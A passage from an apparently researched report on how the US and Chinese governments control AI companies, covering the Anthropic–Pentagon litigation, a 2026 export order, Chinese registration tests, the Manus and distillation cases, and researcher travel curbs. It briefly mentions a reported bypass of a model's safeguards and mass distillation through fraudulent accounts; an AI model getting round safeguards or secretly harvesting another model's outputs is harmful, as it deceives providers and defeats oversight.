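The courts did conflict over free speech, because they disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Under the test Lin applied, if a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, the government must prove it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain risk. Officials raised the risk only after the dispute became public, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance". Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons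 for distrust. The D.C. majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term.

Both explanations fit part of the evidence. On February 24 Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, and he would probably have made it even if Anthropic had objected only in private. The boycott is much harder to explain as protection of military software, because it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting. The Justice Department conceded that no law authorized the boycott. Lin considered the boycott and Trump's ban, while the D.C. majority ruled on exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

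The judges also differed on procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. She cited a 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit had required the Pentagon to give notice before putting Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. majority held that the need for speed justified giving Anthropic its hearing afterwards. It also thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because the Pentagon had sent its evidence on March 19 and Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's response on June 3.

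War made the D.C. judges more cautious about interfering. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority wrote that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks.

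The September ruling left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocked Trump's ban and the boycott. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.

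### Security, politics and bargaining

The best security argument for the Pentagon applies even if Anthropic is not hostile. A commander who learns in the middle of an operation that a model will not perform a task has a real problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case.

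This argument justifies changing suppliers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may do so, and Amodei had offered to help. But the argument does not explain why Michael still wanted a contract the day after the designation, or why the government later sought Anthropic's next model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) called it "awkward" to treat a company as a threat while hoping to use its technology against foreign adversaries.

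Politics probably played a part as well. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". In an internal memo of February 27, Amodei blamed the government's treatment of Anthropic on the company's support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump, though he was not a neutral observer. Hegseth may also have wanted to show other suppliers the consequences of refusing. Even the three D.C. judges, in their April order, said Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

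An external threat therefore explains this case only indirectly. In Lin's account of Michael's memo, the danger came from Anthropic, not from China or any other rival. The approaching war with Iran may have made officials less willing to tolerate doubt about a supplier, but the demand for unrestricted use dated from the previous fall. Some of Anthropic's supporters used the rivalry with other countries as an argument against the Pentagon. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials were among those who urged the full court to rehear the case, in filings arguing that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI.

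### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the lawsuits went on, Anthropic developed a model that other parts of the government wanted. On April 7, after briefing officials at several agencies, it announced a preview of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later, Amodei had productive talks with senior White House officials, and news reports from around that time described the NSA and NASA using Mythos. For about two months, officials knew about the model's hacking ability and used the model, but did not restrict who else could use it.

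That changed within days of the June release of Mythos 5, for approved organizations, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the June 12 order. According to Techdirt, a technology blog strongly critical of the administration, the report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because of how export law works. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule is an old one for weapons and chip designs, but it is very hard to apply to a service with millions of users, because a company rarely knows a customer's citizenship. An order that formally excluded only foreigners thus removed the models from the American market too. (It also cut off users in allied countries.)

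Export law also gives companies less protection in court. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get an export license, as it did in 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Congress has exempted such decisions from most of the ordinary court review that Anthropic used against the Pentagon. Companies are left mainly with constitutional claims, such as the free speech argument that Daniel Bernstein won over his encryption program. Anthropic complied and had its models back on June 30, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have produced a final ruling.

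A real but exaggerated fear of hackers is the motive for the order that best fits the known facts, although the government has not published its evidence. It is also reasonable to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic again, since the order came during the Pentagon dispute, but they would then have had little reason to leave the company's other models alone or to lift the order after eighteen days. Commercial rivalry is another possible motive because Amazon develops its own models, but Amazon was also a large shareholder and stood to lose if Anthropic's products went off the market.

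### Voluntary access and the September accord

In Executive Order 14409, the government had dealt with the same danger by inviting developers to share their models early. Besides improving safety, this would let intelligence agencies use the models sooner. The invitation was harder to decline after June 12, because every developer had seen the Commerce Department take a product off the market with a letter.

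The companies did not all want the same rules. According to press reporting quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which would help the two start-ups keep their position. The White House was then working on the framework it later kept private. If the executives were right, some of the pressure for control came from companies that expected to benefit from it.

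On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and appoint outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters.

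These commitments put the state near the bottom of the scale of control. An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own safety procedures, but officials gain no power to stop a release. No statute backs the accord, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The companies know, however, that the government could still respond through contracts or export controls. They also have a reason of their own to sign, since a promise negotiated with the White House may be easier to live with than a law passed by Congress.

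### Government shareholding

The clearest American case of state ownership in the AI industry is the government's acquisition of about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government paid $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Officials presented the deal as a way to secure domestic production of advanced chips. The United States then depended heavily on factories in Taiwan, so the concern was partly about an external threat, since a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply.

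Intel had little room to refuse the deal. It was losing money and needed the grants, and two weeks earlier Trump had demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Intel agreed but warned investors that government ownership could hurt its foreign business, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue. The government became a major owner of Intel but gained no right to decide what the company makes. It took no board seat and agreed, with some exceptions, to vote with the company's directors.

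Money was an openly stated motive. Trump boasted about the value of the shares and said he wanted more such deals. That same month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. These payments would not reduce any security risk the chips posed.

Proposals for the AI developers have even less to do with foreign threats. Supporters of the reported plan for a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI, and of larger public funds, mostly want to share the profits from AI. The leading developers can raise large sums from private investors, so the government cannot offer them a rescue as it did Intel.

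### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Neither company has said which systems are affected, but both say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

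No report has identified a legal order behind the request. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The NSA thus obtained more secrecy, but the companies did not announce the halt it wanted.

The danger is plausible, since a foreign government could use a new method of breaking codes to read American messages. But the NSA also breaks codes, and an unpublished weakness is useful to it as long as other countries do not know about it. Its officials had similarly mixed motives in the 1970s. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would delay American defenses without stopping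 foreign attackers.

### What set off control and what limited it

New capabilities led to the early-access order, the export order and the cryptography request. The designation of Anthropic followed a dispute over terms, with no sign that Claude had recently become more dangerous. None of these measures followed a publicly known Chinese advance, which counts against the prediction that governments tighten control after learning of a rival's progress, though secret intelligence could change that judgment. Foreign governments still mattered indirectly, because hacking and code-breaking are more alarming when a hostile state might use them.

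A new capability alone did not lead officials to impose a restriction. They mostly cooperated with Anthropic over Mythos in April, when few organizations had access, and stepped in only after the public release and the report about Fable 5's safeguards. This suggests that they cared more about who could use the capability than about its existence. But this evidence covers only one company over two months, and the politics also changed between April and June.

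Congress gave officials many of their powers in response to earlier foreign threats. It passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, the supply chain laws to keep foreign spies and saboteurs out of government computers, and export controls to keep technology from rival states. In 2026 officials used or threatened to use all of these laws against an American company. Fear of foreign enemies can therefore increase state control years later, even when the officials using the powers have other motives.

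Lin suspended the broadest measures, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, within a month, but the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain. This partly supports the prediction that strong courts restrain state control, though Congress can weaken them by writing a broad definition or limiting judicial review. The company survived, and in November it went public in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Its success does not show that the February measures were harmless, because Lin's orders had blocked the most damaging ones since the spring.

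Competition among developers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, since OpenAI was ready to take its place. Mythos was harder to replace, and agencies kept working with Anthropic to get it. A company's importance therefore protects it only where the government lacks a good substitute. Different agencies can also reach opposite conclusions about the same supplier.

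## Case reports from China: how the state directs AI companies

China has no known equivalent of the court record in Anthropic's case. Evidence about how Beijing directs AI companies comes mostly from one-line official notices, leaks to journalists and the visible results. These sources show what officials did more clearly than why.

### The means of direction

Party committees give the Communist Party a channel into a company's management. ByteDance, which created TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao, had a committee by 2018, and its party secretary was also its chief editor. In April of that year, regulators permanently closed the company's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, over vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for content that conflicted with "core socialist values". He promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company and to increase the number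 of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee did not order the closure, but Zhang evidently thought a stronger committee would help restore officials' trust.

Small state shareholdings can carry rights that an ordinary small investor would not get. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary held licenses for ByteDance's Chinese apps, so the seat mattered mainly for what those apps showed. The state did not buy shares in ByteDance's global parent company.

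Registration gives officials power over which chatbots reach the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies need to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the state. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

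By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. These tests apply to products that could influence public opinion, but a company that uses a model only internally does not have to register it. This distinction supports the prediction that concern for regime security leads to strict control of AI that reaches the public.

Data and security reviews let officials stop a business while they investigate it. The internet regulator began a review of the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021, two days after Didi sold shares in New York. The regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app and a year later fined the company about $1.2 billion. Didi gave up its New York listing, and its app did not return to the stores until January 2023.

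The state can also attach conditions to computing capacity. According to The Cairo Review, China's latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, the leasing of capacity, and a national system to monitor and allocate it. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told data centers built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Centers less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. A developer that rents space in such a center has to make its software run on Chinese chips, even if no official contacts it.

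### Informal guidance over chips

Officials often direct companies without publishing an order. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weakened AI chip designed for the Chinese market. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, particularly for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

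The Financial Times reported that a remark by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, insulted senior Chinese officials and influenced their decision to discourage purchases of American chips. Lutnick had said in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing already feared depending on a rival for chips, and Lutnick had now described that dependence as an American goal. But the guidance also helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei win customers, which Beijing wanted in any case.

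Such guidance can delay a company's work, as it did at DeepSeek. After the success of its R1 model in January 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train the next one on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, the less demanding task of running a finished model. The difficulties delayed the new model's release.

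Beijing did not insist on a complete break with Nvidia. In January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had conditionally allowed several companies, including DeepSeek, to buy the more powerful H200. Officials seem to have adjusted their demands when Chinese chips were not good enough, as one would expect if the drawbacks of control limit how far the state takes it.

### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

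The broadest recent use of these powers began in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group from selling shares. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. The government then opened the Didi review, banned tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects, and limited children to three hours of online games a week. In October the competition authority fined the delivery company Meituan about $530 million for conduct similar to Alibaba's.

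Much of the campaign was a response to the power of private companies. Alibaba and Tencent dominated online shopping, payments and messaging, and Ant arranged loans on a huge scale while banks carried most of the risk. American and European regulators were also bringing competition cases against large technology companies at the time, so some of what Beijing did was ordinary regulation. In December 2020 party leaders promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase that covers both monopoly prices and businessmen with too much influence.

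In *The State and Capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) argue that concerns about managing risk drove the party's efforts to discipline business, with antitrust as the public justification. They doubt that Xi's personal preferences explain these efforts, because many of the problems he was reacting to predated him. Small companies and most basic services and manufacturing faced much less pressure, which suggests that officials were worried about firms large enough to challenge them or cause a financial crisis, rather than about private business in general.

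The United States mattered most in the Didi case. Under an American law of December 2020, Chinese companies could lose their listings on American stock exchanges unless US inspectors were allowed to examine their auditors' files. Didi held detailed records of where millions of people, including officials, traveled, and Beijing feared that American authorities might obtain the records. But Didi had also gone ahead with its American listing after China's internet regulator reportedly urged it to wait, so officials may have been punishing disobedience as well as protecting data.

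An American threat does not explain the rest of the campaign well. Limits on children's video gaming do not protect China from a foreign power, and large fines left Chinese companies with less money to compete with American ones. Relations with Washington had been bad since the trade war of 2018, so they cannot easily explain why the campaign began in late 2020. A government worried mainly about the United States would have had good reason to help its biggest technology companies, as Beijing was helping chipmakers at the time.

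Officials began to relax the campaign in 2022, when the economic damage had become clear. Technology companies had lost more than a trillion dollars in market value and were cutting staff. The economy, also held back by pandemic lockdowns and a property slump, grew by only 3 percent that year, and unemployment among young city dwellers reached almost 20 percent in July. In December the leadership said that internet platforms should create jobs and compete internationally. By then the campaign had also achieved much of its purpose. Jack Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and the company settled with regulators for nearly $1 billion that July.

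The chill in the technology sector outlasted the campaign. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, credits DeepSeek and Manus with helping to end the chill. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors, Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

Washington introduced its main chip export controls in October 2022, so the American threat was growing while Beijing relaxed its campaign. This timing fits poorly with the theory that threat leads to control. One explanation is that economic weakness had made control harder to sustain. Another is that rivalry with the United States made private technology companies more valuable, which gave officials a security reason to treat them better. Either way, Beijing gave up the fines and sudden prohibitions but kept the party committees, state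 shareholdings and registration rules.

### How local unrest led police to buy facial recognition

Spending on regime security can also enrich technology companies. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest led Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and how the purchases affected the suppliers. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software registrations of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts between these companies and the police or other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

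The researchers compared each prefecture, usually a city and the surrounding counties, with itself over time, and removed changes that affected the whole country. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 events in a quarter) raised police purchases in the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and most sharply just after it, so the police were mainly reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

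Something else, such as rapid growth in a city, might cause both unrest and police spending, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. When they looked only at differences in unrest that the weather predicted, the estimated effect rose from 0.2 to between 0.35 and 0.38. The larger figure is less secure because the method divides the data at random. Across 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the original 0.2.

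The purchases also appear to have reduced later unrest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had about a quarter less effect where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI purchases. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and state banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than a general enthusiasm for technology in well-run cities. But police did not choose where to buy at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on the purchases themselves. News reports can also miss protests that the authorities kept quiet.

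Suppliers benefited from the contracts. Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Companies also made more products for commercial customers, probably because police contracts gave them money and large amounts of data they could use for other work. Suppliers became three times as likely to start exporting, although the data contain only 176 export deals. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

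Local police therefore influenced the industry's products through their purchases, which they made in response to a domestic threat. Nothing in the study suggests that they had to compel anyone. The result may not apply to chatbots, because a camera system strengthens the police, while a chatbot can also spread criticism of the party. Beraja and colleagues add that a government with a lasting need for AI has a reason to protect its developers' property, which would make seizure less likely.

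### The Manus case

Manus began as a Chinese company. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched its AI agent in March 2025. American policy gave it reasons to leave for Singapore that summer. US rules largely prohibit investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury Department was reportedly examining a funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. As Gordon notes, a Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China.

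On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Meta was paying about $2 billion and said Manus would close its operations in China. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review on January 8, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission summoned to Beijing Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. They could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026).

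Beijing often imposes exit bans on people it may investigate, so the ban alone is not evidence that officials saw Manus as a special danger. But the ban gave them a strong bargaining position, since much of what Meta had bought was the founders' expertise.

The commission ordered the companies to undo the deal on April 27, after Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors such as Tencent had received their money. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data and told its staff to stop using the product, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September, the company was independent again under its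 original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Zhou thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under security review rules that took effect in 2021 (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

The most obvious motive is fear of losing technology to the United States. The deal had drawn criticism in China for that reason, and it would have given a large American developer a team that China had trained. However, Manus's agent relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its technology was less valuable than that of a developer like DeepSeek. Gordon suggests that Beijing may have acted because Manus had plainly tried to shed its Chinese identity. On this view, officials cared less about losing Manus than about stopping other companies from following it. The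 two motives are compatible, because a wave of departures would do much more damage than the loss of one company.

Officials were also scrutinizing how other AI companies raised money. Days before the April order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering rules requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment. According to Gordon's account of that report, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and ByteDance had already received warnings. China's securities regulator was meanwhile discouraging companies from listing in Hong Kong through holding companies registered abroad, a structure that foreign investors like. The law firm Withers explains that the regulator wanted the mainland companies to list their own shares instead.

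These measures could keep existing companies under Beijing's control but lose it some of the next generation. A Chinese founder who stays at home has little access to American money and chips, and one who moves a successful company abroad may now face an investigation. Gordon therefore expects some founders to start their companies overseas from the beginning.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

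In September 2026 a report by the American company Anthropic led Beijing to investigate two of China's best-known AI developers. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly sending requests to Claude and using the answers to improve their own models, a practice called distillation. The companies were Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, more than 151 million of them by Alibaba. Moonshot accounted for about 23 million, and DeepSeek for more than 12 million in two weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*.

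Some of the requests had come from real customers. Anthropic said that Moonshot had passed its users' questions to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, without telling the users. *סערה בסין* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the questions included information about military facilities. Users of a Chinese chatbot may therefore have unknowingly sent sensitive information to an American company.

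The internet regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. The officials feared that military, police and business data had reached the United States, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary of Western press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Rahmoune (2026) reported in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies began checking their own systems. By September 22 the regulator had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

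The regulator targeted the two companies that might have exposed Chinese secrets, which suggests it feared a foreign power and was not acting out of concern for Anthropic's rights. If it had objected to distillation itself, it would have started with Alibaba, whose campaign was by far the largest. This is one of the clearer Chinese cases of an external threat leading to control, because officials acted within two weeks of learning about a specific danger and focused on the companies connected to it.

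### Why Beijing has not nationalized its leading developers

Beijing can get much of what it wants from AI companies without owning them, as the Manus and chip cases show. The Cairo Review essay predicts that Beijing will build a "strategic exoskeleton" of state computing centers, government purchases, technical standards and partnerships with state enterprises around the industry, while the companies remain formally independent. Official doctrine also commits the party to supporting private business alongside the state sector, and a 2025 law on the private economy repeated that commitment. Such promises did not protect Ant or Didi, but officials who favor private companies can cite them.

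State ownership would also worsen the essay's "paradox of control", because a nationalized developer could fall behind if its researchers left. According to the essay, the greater danger in China is that officials could gradually slow the companies down without taking them over, by adding one requirement after another. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips was a small example of this.

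Some American analysts think it doesn't matter who owns Chinese AI companies, because the state has effectively nationalized them already. Their view is reasonable, since Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, officials can stop a founder at the border, and no independent court is likely to intervene. A company that knows this may do what officials want before they ask. The absence of open conflict would then be evidence of control rather than freedom. On September 8, 2026, American security agencies also suggested that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns.

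The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view, that the companies are simply instruments of the state. If they were, officials should not have needed an American report to learn that Chinese military information might be passing through Claude. The government may have known about distillation in general without knowing that companies were forwarding real users' questions, but that would mean it knew quite little about what they did each day. Manus's founders also moved to Singapore and sold their company to an American rival, and officials had to reverse the sale afterward.

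In most of these cases, Chinese officials stopped a company from doing something, such as selling itself, buying a chip or giving a forbidden answer. There are far fewer documented cases of officials telling a leading developer what to build. The push for DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips comes closest, and the company still trained its model on Nvidia's. Prohibitions may be enough to keep technology in the country and suppress criticism, but they cannot make researchers produce a better model. The state's new stake in DeepSeek could let officials direct the company's work as well as restrict it, if the stake came with a board seat and a say over research and releases.

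## Evidence on researchers: travel bans, visas and security investigations

A government can stop a company by suspending its license, blocking its sale or cutting off its supply of chips. Researchers are harder to control because they take their knowledge with them when they move to another employer or country. Much of that knowledge never appears in a paper, including which experiments failed and how engineers kept a long training run from breaking down.

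Researchers can also respond in ways that companies cannot. They can stay in their jobs and do poor work, emigrate before a ban reaches them, or choose another field while they are still students. A student who never enters AI does not appear in official records, so a government may not learn how much harm its restrictions do. Such measures can also backfire badly. The United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and kept him from leaving the country until 1955, when he moved to China, where he went on to lead the development of its missile program.

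Democracies rarely stop their own citizens from leaving. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 that the United States can revoke a passport on national security grounds, in a case about a former CIA officer who had exposed the agency's spies. There is no public sign that the government has done this to an AI researcher. American measures mostly affect foreigners and scientists with foreign ties, limiting what they can learn or work on, while Chinese measures mostly affect China's own citizens, limiting where people with valuable knowledge can go.

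### Advice and passport controls in China, 2025

In late February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Executives were to visit America and its allies only if absolutely necessary. According to the summary in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterward what they had done and whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris. The founder of another AI start-up had canceled an American trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, so the policy began before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

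Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province advised AI executives against traveling to the United States but did not formally ban it, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that travelers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that the United States or an ally might detain an executive to gain an advantage in negotiations. The last fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request.

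Reports in March 2025 said that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state had ordered this. Officials in Zhejiang were also screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. Taking an ordinary engineer's passport makes more sense as a way to prevent leaks and recruitment by rivals than as a way to prevent detention abroad, because Washington would gain little from detaining someone Beijing could easily do without.

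### Permission to travel, 2026

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require some people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. They included founders, researchers and executives, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, pointed out that the report did not make clear whether officials chose them by rank or by role. Beijing had restricted travel by academics, public employees and managers of state-owned enterprises for years, but extending the restrictions to private AI companies was new.

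Employers carried out part of the policy. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes companies collecting passports because the holders might see state or commercial secrets. Some companies presented this as their own policy and others as government guidance. China's law on state secrets already requires people with access to such secrets to get permission before traveling abroad, so officials could apply it to a private engineer by classifying the engineer's work, though it is unknown whether they did so.

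All of this information comes from anonymous sources. Many outlets covered the travel curbs, but most repeated the Journal or Bloomberg, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. The exit bans on Manus's founders are better documented, but officials imposed them while investigating a particular deal.

### What the new rules say

The published law is narrower than the reported practice. On July 31, 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed a decree on exit and entry, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presented largely as a matter of travel safety and orderly paperwork. It took effect on September 15. Article 4, in the translation published as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving:

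| Conduct | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, after a penalty of administrative detention | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
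| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security" | The commerce ministry or other State Council departments | No limit stated |

The third ground matters most for AI researchers, and it is the only one without a maximum length. It requires only that the conduct "may" endanger security, so officials do not have to show that harm occurred.

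Lawyers disagree about how far the article reaches. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read it as requiring an actual violation. In their view, officials cannot use it against people merely because of their job or employer, and it creates no general duty to seek approval before leaving. The Japanese export-control center CISTEC, in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), thinks the article gives officials a clear legal basis to act whenever national security may be at risk, even if no one has broken a specific export rule. The wording favors Song and Guan, though "other regulations" is loose enough to cover a great deal. The dispute may matter little in practice, because the exit law of 2013 already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security.

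Article 6 requires officials to tell people in writing why they are barred from leaving and how they can challenge the decision, unless notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban on the third ground concerns security by definition, so the exception could easily cover most cases in which an AI researcher would want an explanation.

The rules fit a broader expansion of exit bans. Two State Council orders from April 2026 allow exit bans on people, including foreigners, who breach duties on supply-chain security or resist China's countersanctions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed Door Strategy*. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and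 Mail report. That figure covers court-imposed bans and doesn't measure how often officials stop technology workers. Many people learn of a ban only when they try to travel.

The internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers, ABC News reported. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the rules give Beijing a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses them only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express. Companies may add their own travel restrictions. Song and Guan advise them to set controls before staff go abroad and to review the case of anyone planning to join a foreign competitor.

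### The reported extension to families

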